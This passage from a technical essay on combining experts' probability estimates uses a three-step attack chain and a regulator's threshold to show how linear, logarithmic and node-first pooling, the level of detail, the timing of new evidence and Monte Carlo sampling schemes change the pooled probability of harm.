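With the same estimates from the same two experts, the logarithmic pool gives two different probabilities of harm for the three-step chain. The probability is 0.084 when the analyst pools two outcomes (harm and no harm). It is 0.125 when the analyst pools all eight combinations of each step happening or not.

Engineers would usually draw something in between, an event tree, which follows the chain from the start and stops a branch as soon as a step does not happen. A tree for three steps therefore has four endpoints.

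| End of the tree | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 does not happen | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Step 1 happens, step 2 does not | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Steps 1 and 2 happen, step 3 does not | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| All three happen (harm) | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.064 |

The first three geometric means add up to 0.624. Rescaling then gives a third probability of harm, to set beside the other two:

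two outcomes: 0.064 ÷ (0.064 + 0.696) = 0.084

four ends: 0.064 ÷ (0.064 + 0.624) = 0.093

eight combinations: 0.064 ÷ (0.064 + 0.448) = 0.125

The geometric mean for harm stays at 0.064, but the total for "no harm" shrinks as the analyst divides it. A geometric mean falls as opinions move apart, and dividing "no harm" exposes the experts' disagreement about where the chain would stop. In general, splitting an outcome multiplies its geometric mean by a factor that is 1 if the experts agree on how its probability divides among the parts, and smaller the more they disagree. The pooled probabilities change only if this factor differs between outcomes. If the experts disagree about which weekday an attack would fall on, but both think the weekday has no bearing on harm, splitting the outcomes by weekday shrinks both totals by the same factor and leaves the pooled probabilities unchanged.

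Splitting the harm itself lowers the pooled probability of harm. Suppose expert 1 thinks that the harm, if it happens, has a 90% chance of being a power cut and a 10% chance of being a data leak, and expert 2 thinks the reverse. Each kind of harm then has a geometric mean of 0.0192. These add up to 0.0384, and the pooled probability over three outcomes (power cut, data leak, no harm) is 0.052.

The way outcomes are divided can change an event's pooled probability even when the experts agree on it. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives heavy rain 1/3 and light rain 1/6. The logarithmic pool keeps "no rain" at 1/2 if the outcomes are just "rain" and "no rain", but raises it to about 0.515 if rain is divided into heavy and light.

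A linear pool of the experts' whole models gives 0.26 at every level of detail. For the four ends, the averages are 0.5, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.26, and the first three add up to the 0.74 that the linear pool gives "no harm" directly. (This assumes that the experts' own probabilities stay consistent. Someone who gives 0.8 to each of three steps may not say 0.512 when asked about the harm in one go.)

### McConway's theorem

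The linear pool gives the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. The statistician Kevin McConway called this the marginalization property, and in 1981 he proved that, with three or more outcomes, any pooling method that has it must be linear. János Aczél and Carl Wagner had reached the same conclusion a year earlier by requiring that an event's pooled probability depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. As Dietrich and List explain, McConway showed that the two requirements are equivalent. Both proofs also assume that an event's pooled probability is zero if every expert gives it zero.

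A pooling rule has the marginalization property exactly when its pooled probability for any event, such as harm, depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. If the analyst merges every other outcome into "no harm", the rule has only the experts' probabilities for harm to work with. The marginalization property guarantees that any finer division would give the same answer, so the answer can never depend on anything else. Conversely, a rule that uses only the experts' probabilities for harm gives the same answer however the analyst divides the other outcomes.

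The rest of the argument is the same as in the previous section. When probability moves from one outcome to another while a third stays fixed, pooling a sum must give the sum of the pooled parts. Dietrich and List identify this condition as Cauchy's functional equation, and only a weighted sum with fixed weights satisfies it.

With only two outcomes, there is no third outcome to hold fixed while probability moves between the others, so the only remaining constraint is that the pooled probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. The logarithmic pool satisfies this constraint because the geometric mean of the odds against an event is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the odds for it. The logarithmic pool of a single yes-or-no question therefore depends only on the answers to that question. It depends on how finely the outcomes are divided only when there are three or more.

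The condition about zeros excludes negative weights and the fixed distribution that Genest's theorem allows. Without it, an analyst could give each expert a weight of 0.4 and give the remaining 0.2 to a fixed distribution that treats all eight combinations of steps as equally likely. The probability of harm would then be 0.233 at any level of detail. But even if the two experts agreed on everything, pooling would shift their shared opinion towards the fixed distribution, which a panel would find hard to accept.

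So an analyst who wants an answer that does not depend on how events are divided has few pooling rules to choose from. These rules do not preserve independence between steps, as the previous section described, and they can give different answers depending on whether the analyst pools before or after learning new evidence.

### Merging and splitting the steps

Node-first pooling gives answers that depend on how events are divided, even with the linear rule at each node, because it multiplies the averages afterwards. Suppose the analyst replaces steps 2 and 3 with a single question about how likely both are to follow if step 1 happens. Expert 1 answers 0.64 and expert 2 answers 0.04, which average 0.34. The probability of harm becomes 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17, up from 0.125. If the analyst merges all three steps, node-first pooling is the same as output pooling and gives 0.26.

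Splitting steps has the opposite effect and lowers the answer. Suppose the analyst cuts each step in half, and each expert finds the two halves equally hard. Expert 1's 0.8 becomes two half-steps of about 0.894, and expert 2's 0.2 becomes two of about 0.447. The average for each half-step is about 0.671, so the probability for a whole step is now 0.671 × 0.671 = 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the probability of harm falls to 0.091. As the steps are split further in the same way, the answer falls towards 0.064, the geometric mean of the experts' final figures.

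| Steps in the model | Node-first, linear | Node-first, logarithmic | Linear pool of whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six half-steps | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.26 |
| Three steps | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Step 1, then steps 2 and 3 merged | 0.17 | 0.107 | 0.26 |
| One merged step | 0.26 | 0.084 | 0.26 |

Extra detail can also raise the node-first linear answer. Suppose expert 1 thinks all the difficulty of a step lies in its second half (probabilities of 1 and then 0.8), and expert 2 thinks it all lies in the first (0.2 and then 1). The averages for the two halves are 0.6 and 0.9, and their product gives the step 0.54, up from 0.5 before the split. The answer rises when the covariance between the experts' probabilities for the two halves is negative, as it is here, and falls when it is positive.

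### Whoever chooses the detail can move the result

The regulator with the $10 million ceiling will forbid any activity whose probability of harm exceeds 0.2. With node-first linear pooling, a company seeking approval would want the analyst to divide the attack into three steps, which gives an expected loss of $6.25 million, or preferably six, which gives about $4.6 million. An opponent would want a single question about the harm, which gives $13 million. Each side could present its version as a reasonable description of the same attack without persuading any expert to change an estimate.

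Dietrich and List discuss this kind of influence as agenda manipulation, where the agenda is the set of events the group assigns probabilities to. Pooling the probabilities for each event separately prevents this manipulation, so adding hail to the agenda cannot change the group's probability of snow. Formally, adding hail splits every possible world into two, one where it hails and one where it doesn't.

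The logarithmic pool can give an event a different probability when the outcomes are divided more finely. Suppose two experts each give snow a probability of 0.5, and each gives hail a probability of 0.5 if it snows. If it does not snow, expert 1 gives hail 0.8 and expert 2 gives it 0.2. Pooling their judgments about snow alone gives snow a probability of 0.5. If hail is included, the geometric means of the experts' probabilities add up to 0.5 for the two outcomes with snow and 0.4 for the two without, so the pooled probability of snow rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.

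The way events are divided can affect results even when the analyst acts in good faith. An analyst may split a step because good data exist for one half of it, and the reported risk will fall partly because of the data and partly because pooling is applied to more steps. The division also affects comparisons between scenarios. Suppose one expert gives each of two attacks a probability of 0.512 and another gives each 0.008. The analyst describes one attack in three steps and the other in six, splitting each step evenly in two. Node-first linear pooling makes the six-step attack look about a quarter less likely, so a budget that follows the ranking would give lower priority to the attack that had been studied in more detail.

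### What a fixed answer throws away

Kyburg and Pittarelli consider the marginalization property a disadvantage of linear pooling. In their example, a man wants to know whether Richard Nixon legally resides in New Jersey or California, so he asks two political science professors he has never met. Because he suspects that professors are often eccentric, he also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The first professor gives New Jersey a probability of 0.85 and is certain that Nixon is human. The second gives New Jersey 0.9 and is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial.

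If only the answers about residence were available, equal weights would make sense, and the linear pool would be 0.875. With all the answers, Kyburg and Pittarelli would give the first professor a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, which makes the probability 0.85. A rule with the marginalization property must give the same probability in both cases, so it cannot use what the other question revealed. Kyburg and Pittarelli concede that the two professors' answers are close anyway, and that people who believe in extraterrestrials on Earth may reliably keep track of the celebrities they suspect.

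The loss could be much bigger in a risk model. Suppose expert 2 gave 0.2 for step 2 because they believed no attacker had ever managed it, but incident records list several who have. An analyst who sees only the final figures, 0.512 and 0.008, has no reason to doubt expert 2 and would report the average, 0.26. If the analyst also saw the figure for step 2 and the reasoning behind it, they might discount expert 2 heavily and report a figure much closer to 0.512.

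An analyst can still use the linear pool, because the theorem restricts how a rule uses the experts' opinions once the weights are set, not where the weights come from. Dong and colleagues interviewed eight experts about flows of steel through the US economy and set the weights using questions whose answers they could check. One such question might be what fraction of American pig iron went to Indiana in a given period. Weights from a separate test stay the same however the analyst divides the events in the model. But if the analyst changes the weights after seeing an odd answer inside the model, the rule again depends on which questions were on the list.

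Combinations of events raise another objection. Dietrich and List find it implausible to pool opinions about a combination without looking at opinions about its parts. They also note that people may be unable to judge the combination at all, because its probability depends on how the parts are connected. Most of the events that McConway's theorem covers are such combinations. Three yes-or-no steps generate 256 events and four generate 65,536, and nobody has a considered opinion about more than a few of them.

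Harm in a chain of events is also a combination, since it happens only when every step does. On this view, the group should pool its members' judgments about each step and calculate the probability of harm from the pooled judgments.

A weaker version of the theorem still holds when the composite events are taken off the agenda. If the agenda has only the three steps and their opposites, some non-linear rules can pool each event separately and still leave open every combination of conditional certainties that all the experts' figures leave open. Once the harm is added, one of Dietrich and List's theorems shows that only a linear pool meets both conditions. That theorem applies because the harm is logically tied to the steps, in that any two of them can happen without it but all three cannot. Linear pooling gives 0.5 for each step and 0.26 for the harm. A supporter of node-first pooling must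 therefore deny that the group's figure for harm should depend only on the experts' figures for harm.

The objection to composite events supports that denial but doesn't establish where to stop dividing events. A step such as "the intruder gets into the network" combines finding a weakness, building a tool that exploits it and using the tool undetected. An analyst who first pools judgments about the basic events, as Dietrich and List propose, must still decide which events in the model are basic, and with node-first pooling that decision changes the answer from 0.091 to 0.26.

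### Ways to settle the level of detail

The simplest remedy is to agree on the division before anyone gives a number. The analyst publishes the list of steps or outcomes, the experts accept it, and nobody changes it after seeing the estimates. This also completes the definition of the logarithmic (geometric) pool, which Elkin and Pettigrew define relative to a chosen partition, a set of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility. Every event the group cares about must be a union of these outcomes. A group with probabilities only for a die landing on six, on an even number and on a number below four has no suitable partition to pool over.

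Fixing the division of events early stops people from trying several divisions and picking the one that gives the answer they want. It doesn't make the division a good one, and someone who can predict how the experts will disagree can still choose it strategically.

A second repair is to pool at the finest level on which the experts agree the differences matter, and add the results to get every coarser figure. The figures are then consistent whichever pooling rule the analyst uses. The factor that governs the logarithmic pool can also be used to tell when to stop dividing events. Further detail changes nothing if the experts agree about it or all consider it irrelevant to the rest of the model. In the running example, the finest level depends on what the steps are. If they are failures of three safeguards that are always switched on, all eight combinations are possible, and the logarithmic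 pool gives 0.125. If they are stages of an attack, it makes no sense to ask whether malicious code ran on a network the intruder never entered, so the event tree has only four outcomes and the pool gives 0.093.

Pooling at the finest level also requires each expert's probability for every combination. According to Dong and colleagues, asking people directly for a joint distribution over several quantities is very hard, so analysts typically ask about each quantity separately and combine the answers. If an expert considers the steps independent, the analyst can calculate the probabilities of all eight combinations from three figures. Otherwise the analyst has to ask about each step under each set of earlier outcomes, or assume a pattern of dependence that the expert never stated.

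Under node-first pooling, merging two neighboring steps changes the answer by the covariance between the experts' figures for them. An analyst can therefore merge the steps when one belief explains an expert's answers to both, and keep them apart when the answers come from unrelated knowledge. The analyst has to ask the experts for their reasons, because two experts' figures are too few to tell which case applies.

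When the reasons are unclear, the analyst can run the model at several levels of detail and report all the results. In the regulator's case, the results fall on both sides of 0.2, so approval depends on the diagram's level of detail as well as on the experts' judgments.

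## Pooling before or after new evidence

New evidence about a harm often arrives after the experts have given their probabilities. The analyst can update the pooled probability, or ask each expert to update and then pool the revised probabilities. Suppose the three-step chain is an attack, and a monitoring system raises an alarm. Both experts agree that the system does this in 40% of attacks that cause harm and 10% of attacks that do not. The alarm is therefore four times as likely if the attack will cause harm, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds of harm by four, whatever they were before.

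The alarm raises expert 1's probability of harm from 0.512 to 0.808 and expert 2's from 0.008 to 0.031. The linear pool of the revised probabilities is 0.419. If the analyst instead pools first and then updates on the alarm, the pooled probability rises from 0.26 to 0.584. Logarithmic pooling over the two outcomes, harm and no harm, gives 0.269 in either order.

| Pooling rule | Before the alarm | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
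|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | 0.584 | 0.419 |
| Logarithmic | 0.084 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling before updating on new evidence always gives the same result as pooling afterward. Madansky proposed this requirement in 1964. In Dietrich and List's definition, it must hold for every set of opinions and every likelihood function, which gives the probability of the evidence in each possible world. The experts must share the likelihood function, so they may disagree about the harm but not about how strongly the evidence bears on it.

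If a rule lacks this property, whoever controls the timing can influence the result. Suppose a security test comes out clean, and everyone thinks a clean test is 1.5 times as likely if no harm is coming. With the linear pool, pooling first gives a probability of 0.190 and updating first gives 0.208. At 50 attempts a year and $1 million per success, the expected damage is $9.5 million or $10.4 million, so the regulator with the $10 million ceiling would allow the activity if the panel pooled first and forbid it if the experts updated first. The company would therefore want the panel to pool its judgments before the test. Panel members can have a similar incentive. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) cites Howard Raiffa's observation that people may try to gain influence by insisting that the group count their opinions before an experiment's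 result is known.

### Why the order makes no difference to the logarithmic pool

The proof takes one line. Let p₁ and p₂ be the experts' probabilities for some world, and let L be the likelihood of the evidence in that world. Updating multiplies each expert's probability by L and then rescales. Leaving the rescaling aside, the logarithmic pool of the updated probabilities is

(p₁L)^w₁ × (p₂L)^w₂ = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × L^(w₁ + w₂) = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × L

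Pooling first and then multiplying by L also gives the last expression. The two orders therefore give proportional distributions, and since each distribution sums to one, they are identical.

The last step works only if the weights add up to one. If each expert had a weight of one, the alarm would count twice and multiply the pooled odds by 16. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' Bayesian evidence. In those terms, the alarm adds the same amount to each expert's log-odds, and therefore to their average.

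Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that under certain regularity conditions only a weighted geometric mean, with weights that add up to one, is externally Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, found a somewhat larger family. Faria and Smith explain the two main conditions behind this result: there are at least four possible worlds, and the pooled probability of a world, apart from rescaling, depends only on which world it is and on the experts' probabilities for it. Under these conditions, the rule must be a weighted geometric mean of the same kind, multiplied by a fixed factor for each world. The factor drops out if the group must also keep any opinion that all the experts share.

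A single yes-or-no question has only two possible worlds, so some other rules also give the same result whether pooling comes before or after the new evidence. The median is one such rule when the number of experts is odd, because shared evidence moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount and leaves the middle expert in the middle.

Evidence can also be uncertain. If the system's log is damaged, the experts may come to think an alarm more likely without being sure there was one. Jeffrey conditioning is a rule for updating on such evidence. In *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, Wagner (2010) showed that an externally Bayesian rule gives the same answer whether the experts' probabilities are pooled before or after the update, provided the experts agree on the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of an alarm. If they agree only on the resulting probability, the answers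 can differ. For example, if both experts end up at 0.7 for an alarm, the logarithmic pool over the four combinations of alarm and harm gives an alarm a probability of only 0.63.

### Evidence that only one expert has

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that every expert receives. If only expert 1 hears the alarm, expert 2's figure stays at 0.008. Because expert 1 has half the weight, the logarithmic pool then raises the odds by a factor of two, the square root of four, and gives 0.155 instead of 0.269.

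For private evidence, Dietrich and List propose a different condition, individualwise Bayesianity, which requires that updating one expert before pooling give the same answer as updating the group afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy it. These pools multiply the experts' probabilities for each world together, multiply the result by a fixed distribution, and then rescale. They count private evidence in full, but they count shared evidence once for every expert who has it. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling when the experts have the same information and multiplicative pooling when their information does not overlap.

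Most panels fall between these cases. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, describes the trade-off in terms of the weight given to each source. Choosing weights that add up to one assumes the sources are completely redundant and tends to produce cautious probabilities, while giving every source a weight of one assumes they are independent and can produce overconfident probabilities.

### Reweighting the experts

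The linear pool depends on the order because the alarm is also evidence about the experts. Before it sounded, their figures implied these probabilities of an alarm:

expert 1: 0.4 × 0.512 + 0.1 × 0.488 = 0.254

expert 2: 0.4 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.992 = 0.102

Expert 1 predicted the alarm about 2.5 times as well. To repair the linear pool, the analyst multiplies each expert's weight by that expert's probability for the alarm and rescales. Equal weights become 0.712 and 0.288, and the pool of the updated figures is

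0.712 × 0.808 + 0.288 × 0.031 = 0.584

This matches the result of pooling first. Updating the mixture over experts when a step happens includes the same adjustment, so an analyst who updates a pooled 0.26 makes it without noticing, while one who updates the experts first has to make it deliberately, using each expert's original figures.

Like the mixture, the adjustment assumes that one expert is right about the whole attack. Without that assumption, raising expert 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.71 after a single alarm is a large change. The logarithmic pool, by contrast, keeps the experts' weights fixed whatever the evidence. Suppose both experts treat attempts at step 1 as independent, and incident records then show that 4 of 20 attempts succeeded. This record is about 17 million times more likely under expert 2's figure of 0.2 than under expert 1's 0.8. If neither expert changes their figure,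 the linear pool gives the next attempt a 0.2 probability of success. The logarithmic pool still gives 0.5, because the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities is 0.4 for both success and failure, and these are rescaled to sum to 1. Real experts would probably revise their figures after such a record, but the logarithmic pool relies on them to do so.

According to Faria and Smith, the statistician Dennis Lindley found it perverse to fix the weights in advance, since later evidence can show who is the better forecaster. Externally Bayesian rules can only partly avoid fixing them. The weights may depend on the experts' opinions, but shared evidence cannot change the weights because, as Dietrich and List point out, two sets of opinions must get the same weights if shared evidence could turn one set into the other.

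Analysts may pool first because the data arrive later. Dong and colleagues combined their eight experts' distributions into one prior for the steel model, then updated it with data from the US Geological Survey and the World Steel Association.

### Evidence about one step

Evidence in a risk model often concerns a single step. Suppose the analyst learns that step 1 has happened. The probability of harm is now 0.64 under expert 1's model and 0.04 under expert 2's. The linear pool gives 0.34 if the experts update first, and 0.26 ÷ 0.5 = 0.52 if the analyst pools their complete models first.

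The logarithmic pool over harm and no harm does not help here, because the experts do not share a likelihood. Given no harm, expert 1 assigns step 1 a probability of 0.59 and expert 2 assigns it 0.19. The experts do share a likelihood over the four ends of the event tree, because step 1 either happened or did not at each end. The logarithmic pool over those ends gives 0.222 whether the experts are pooled before or after the new evidence.

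Faria and Smith developed a version of external Bayesianity for networks, called conditional external Bayesianity. They assume that the experts agree on the diagram and disagree only about the probabilities in it. Their version applies the requirement at each node separately, with the values of the node's parents held fixed. A logarithmic pool at each node satisfies it, and the weights can differ between nodes or depend on the values of the parents. If a node has at least four possible values and a technical condition like the one described earlier holds, the pool there must have a logarithmic form.

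The requirement covers only evidence that leaves the agreed diagram intact. Faria and Smith call this a cutting likelihood. Such evidence splits into pieces, each about one node and its parents. A report that at least one of two independent safeguards has failed does not qualify, because it makes the safeguards dependent, since if the first held, the second must have failed. The diagram must also be decomposable, meaning that any two parents of the same node are connected by an arrow. If they are not, the analyst can add the missing arrow, but this ignores an independence that the experts had agreed on.

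Suppose new evidence bears only on step 1 and is four times as likely if the step happens as if it doesn't. Updating on it raises expert 1's probability for the step from 0.8 to 0.94 and expert 2's from 0.2 to 0.5. The logarithmic pool of the updated probabilities is 0.8, and the analyst gets the same result by pooling first and then updating the pooled 0.5. A linear pool at the node gives only 0.72 if the experts update first.

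The alarm is harder to handle because it depends on whether the last step happens but is evidence about all three steps. With node-first pooling, the alarm raises the probability of harm from 0.125 to 0.364. If each expert updates their own model first and the analyst then pools each step, the logarithmic pool gives 0.361 and the linear pool gives 0.25. The experts disagree about how strongly an alarm supports step 2. If step 1 has happened, an alarm is 3.4 times more likely with step 2 than without it in expert 1's model, and 1.6 times more likely in expert 2's.

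Faria and Smith remove the remaining difference by working backwards through the diagram with the group's own figures:

1. The experts update step 3, and the analyst pools their answers to get 0.8.
2. The group's original 0.5 for step 3 makes an alarm 2.5 times likelier with step 2 than without it. Both experts use that factor for step 2, and their pooled figure is 0.714.
3. The same reasoning gives a factor of 1.75 for step 1, and a pooled figure of 0.636.

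The product is 0.8 × 0.714 × 0.636 = 0.364, which matches the result of pooling first. Faria and Smith prove that both orders give the same result for any decomposable diagram, as long as the evidence is of the right kind and each node's weights depend only on its parents. However, experts have to use the group's view of the evidence instead of their own. Faria and Smith acknowledge that the updating is strictly externally Bayesian only if no nodes are connected, as with three independent safeguards.

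### The conflict between the two requirements

By McConway's theorem, a rule whose answers do not depend on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes must be a linear pool. In 1984 Genest proved that such a rule cannot also be externally Bayesian unless it ignores all but one of the experts. The result follows from the theorem and the alarm example under these conditions:

- There are at least three possible outcomes.
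- The group uses one fixed rule for every set of opinions and every piece of shared evidence.
- If every expert gives an event zero probability, so does the group.

The first requirement then makes the rule a linear pool with fixed weights. If expert 1 has a weight w, pooling before the alarm is equivalent to changing that weight to

0.254w ÷ (0.254w + 0.102(1 − w))

This equals w only if w is 0 or 1, so the two orders give the same result only when one expert has all the weight. Without the condition about zeros, one more kind of rule qualifies, but it is useless because it always gives the same outcome a probability of 1, whatever the experts think.

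With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool meets both requirements. A group can therefore meet both if it needs only a probability of harm and expects everyone to agree on how any new evidence bears on harm. If it also wants probabilities for the steps, it has to give up one of the requirements.

In *Combining Probability Distributions*, Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the early research on these questions and classified the proposed solutions. The table compares the methods in the running example by the main properties discussed, including those from the work on independence.

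| Method | Keeps a probability of harm that all experts share | Keeps independence between steps that all experts accept | Same answer however finely outcomes are divided | Same answer before or after shared evidence | Allows different weights at different steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool of whole models | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the analyst reweights the experts | No |
| Logarithmic pool of whole models | No | Only if it holds whatever else is known | No | Yes | No |
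| Node-first, linear | No | Yes, if the diagram shows it | No | No | Yes |
| Node-first, logarithmic | No | Yes, if the diagram shows it | No | For evidence that leaves the diagram intact, with backward updating | Yes |
| One expert's model alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Lindley's objection

Lindley rejected choosing a pooling rule by axioms like these. The laws of probability constrain a person who holds beliefs and acts on them, but a pooled distribution does not represent any person's beliefs, so it need not satisfy either requirement. For Lindley, the distribution that matters is the one a particular decision maker reaches by treating the experts' answers as evidence.

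Such a decision maker can violate external Bayesianity for good reason. The earlier formula for two experts with independent evidence multiplies their odds and divides by the prior odds. With a prior of 0.05, the experts' figures of 0.512 and 0.008 give the decision maker a probability of 0.14, and the alarm raises it to 0.39. If the experts hear the alarm first, their figures are 0.808 and 0.031, and the decision maker must also update the prior, from 0.05 to 0.17, which again gives 0.39. Applying the original formula to the new figures with the prior still at 0.05 gives 0.72, because it counts the alarm twice. The decision maker is consistent because the prior is updated along with the experts' figures, which a fixed formula for those figures alone cannot do.

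One reply depends on how the pooled distribution will be used. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which every member adopts as their own belief, from a compromise, which members use only when acting for the group. Lindley's premise does not apply to a consensus, because the members believe it, and they should update it as they would any other belief. A regulator may still act on a compromise even though it is nobody's belief, and the company in the earlier example could then profit from choosing when to pool. External Bayesianity protects the procedure from this manipulation, even if rationality does not require it.

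A second, practical reply is that an externally Bayesian group does not have to meet again once the data are in, a point Faria and Smith credit to Genest. The panel can publish its pooled model, and anyone who accepts its likelihoods can update the model with new incident records and get the answer the panel would have reached. A Bayesian analysis needs a single decision maker whose prior everyone accepts, and a panel may not have one.

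These replies give reasons for wanting external Bayesianity, but they do not show that the logarithmic pool gives a good probability, since a rule that always adopts the same expert's probability is also externally Bayesian.

### Geometric pooling as a way to learn

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the logarithmic pool by Lindley's own standard, asking when it gives the answer a Bayesian would reach. In their basic setting, everyone starts from the same prior. Each person privately learns that some possibilities are false, updates, and announces the resulting probabilities.

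Suppose everyone begins with 0.5 for each of the three steps, so the four ends of the event tree have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Expert 1 learns that step 1 happened. Expert 2 learns that the second defense blocked nothing, so the attack did not stop at step 2. Their updated probabilities are

| End of the tree | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
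| Step 1 does not happen | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Step 1 happens, step 2 does not | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Steps 1 and 2 happen, step 3 does not | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.5 |
| All three happen (harm) | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.5 |

Someone who knew both facts would give harm a probability of 0.5, as the logarithmic pool does. The linear pool gives 0.208, because it leaves more than half of the probability on ends that one of the experts has ruled out. Genest and Zidek had criticized the logarithmic pool because one expert can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability. The veto is an advantage here, because experts rule out an outcome only when they know it is false. Baccelli and Stewart show that, under certain assumptions, logarithmic pooling is the only method that always gives the Bayesian answer in such cases. It keeps an advantage over linear pooling when they partly relax the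 assumption of a common prior.

The experts have to report the whole tree. If they report only their probabilities of harm, 0.25 and 0.167, the logarithmic pool is 0.205, slightly below the linear pool.

The result also depends on the evidence being all-or-nothing. A private fact has a likelihood of one where it is true and zero where it is false, and raising either number to the power of a half leaves it unchanged. The same power reduces a private alarm's likelihood ratio from four to two, which halves its effect on the log-odds, as happened when only expert 1 heard the alarm.

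The setting does not fit the two experts in the main example. Each gives every endpoint of the tree some probability, so neither has ruled anything out. If they had started from the same prior, they would still agree, yet one puts the probability of harm at 0.512 and the other at 0.008. Their disagreement must come from different priors or less conclusive evidence, and in those cases the argument supports the logarithmic pool much less strongly.

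## Sampling experts in a Monte Carlo simulation

In the examples so far, each expert gave a single probability for each step. Experts on real panels usually give a range as well, and analysts carry the ranges through the risk model with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model thousands of times on randomly drawn inputs. For a chain of steps it works like this:

1. For each expert and each step, the analyst fits a probability distribution to the expert's best guess and range.
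2. The computer draws one value for each step.
3. It multiplies the values and records the result.
4. It repeats the drawing and multiplying thousands of times.

The average of the recorded results is the pooled probability of harm, and their spread shows how unsure the panel is about it.

Suppose expert 1's best guess for each step is 0.875, with 90% confidence that the true value lies between 0.57 and 0.96. A beta distribution, a curve that stays between 0 and 1, fits these answers and has a mean of 0.8. Expert 2's answers are the mirror image, with a best guess of 0.125 and a range from 0.04 to 0.43, and the fitted distribution has a mean of 0.2. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, note that people asked for a best guess tend to give the mode, the peak of the curve, and that combining modes directly is unsound.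 Cubing expert 1's best guess gives 0.67, while cubing the mean gives 0.512.

For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as attempts per year, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

With a lowest value of 20 attempts, a most likely value of 40 and a highest of 120, the mean is 50.

An expert's ranges make the results vary from run to run, but they don't change that expert's average, 0.512 or 0.008, as long as the draws for different steps are independent. The means, 0.8 and 0.2, are therefore enough to compare ways of drawing the experts.

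### Two ways to draw the experts

The computer can pick an expert afresh at every step, or pick one at the start of each run and use that person's figures throughout. In the code, the line that picks the expert sits either inside or outside the loop over the steps. Either way, each step gets 0.8 in half of the runs and 0.2 in the other half, so charts of the inputs look identical. The results do not:

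| Probability of harm | Fresh expert at each step | One expert per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.512 | 1/8 of runs | 1/2 of runs |
| 0.128 | 3/8 | none |
| 0.032 | 3/8 | none |
| 0.008 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Chance of exceeding 0.2 | 12.5% | 50% |

Averaged over many iterations, choosing an expert separately at each step gives the same result as node-first linear pooling, while using one expert for the whole iteration gives the same result as linear output pooling. An analyst can use the first scheme unintentionally by merging the experts' distributions into one composite for each step and then sampling the composites independently. The composites keep the full range of opinion at every step but not the record of which expert held which opinion. An analyst can tell which scheme a simulation used by plotting the values drawn for step 1 against those for step 2.

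The sampling scheme matters even more when a decision depends on the chance of exceeding a limit. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. In the running example, the regulator's ceiling of $10 million a year corresponds to a probability of harm of 0.2. If the regulator tolerates a 20% chance that the true figure exceeds the ceiling, the activity passes when the computer picks a fresh expert at each step but fails when it picks one expert per run. If the regulator tolerates only a 10% chance, the activity fails under both schemes.

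The 50% from drawing one expert per run is also easy to interpret, because one of the two experts, with half the weight, puts the harm above the limit. The 12.5% is the chance of drawing expert 1 three times in a row. We learn little about the panel from it unless being right at one step is unrelated to being right at the next.

For a harm with two alternative routes, using one expert per run lowers the average probability of harm from 0.75 to 0.66 but still widens the spread. The chance that the probability exceeds 0.9 rises from 25% to 50%. An analyst who checks only the average could conclude that the one-expert scheme is less alarming.

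The schemes also need different numbers of runs. Suppose one member of a panel of ten gives 0.8 to each of the three steps and the other nine give 0.01. With a fresh expert at each step, the 0.8 expert is drawn at all three steps in only one run in 1,000 on average, yet that combination supplies about 73% of the average of 0.0007. A simulation of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of never drawing it, and its estimate will then typically be about 0.0002. With one expert per run, the 0.8 expert is drawn in about a tenth of the runs. Giving every expert exactly the same number of runs removes the remaining chance variation in how often each is drawn.

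### Why the inputs might move together

Drawing one expert per run makes the values for different steps rise and fall together. In reality they may do so for three reasons, and this method accounts for only one.

The scheme accounts for differences between the experts, such as expert 1 being generally pessimistic about security and expert 2 generally optimistic. It keeps any pattern that links a person's average estimates, including the opposite pattern, in which an expert who worries about the network's entrance is relaxed about its interior.

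An expert's uncertainties about different steps can also be linked. If expert 1's figure for step 1 is too low because the attackers are more skilled than expert 1 believes, the figures for steps 2 and 3 are probably too low as well. A simulation that picks expert 1 and then draws three independent values from expert 1's ranges leaves out this link. If each expert is uncertain about only one thing, and the computer draws one value per run for all three steps, expert 1's average result rises from 0.512 to 0.545, expert 2's from 0.008 to 0.018, and the pooled probability from 0.26 to 0.282.

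For any two steps, the total covariance is

covariance of the experts' averages + average covariance within each expert's own uncertainty

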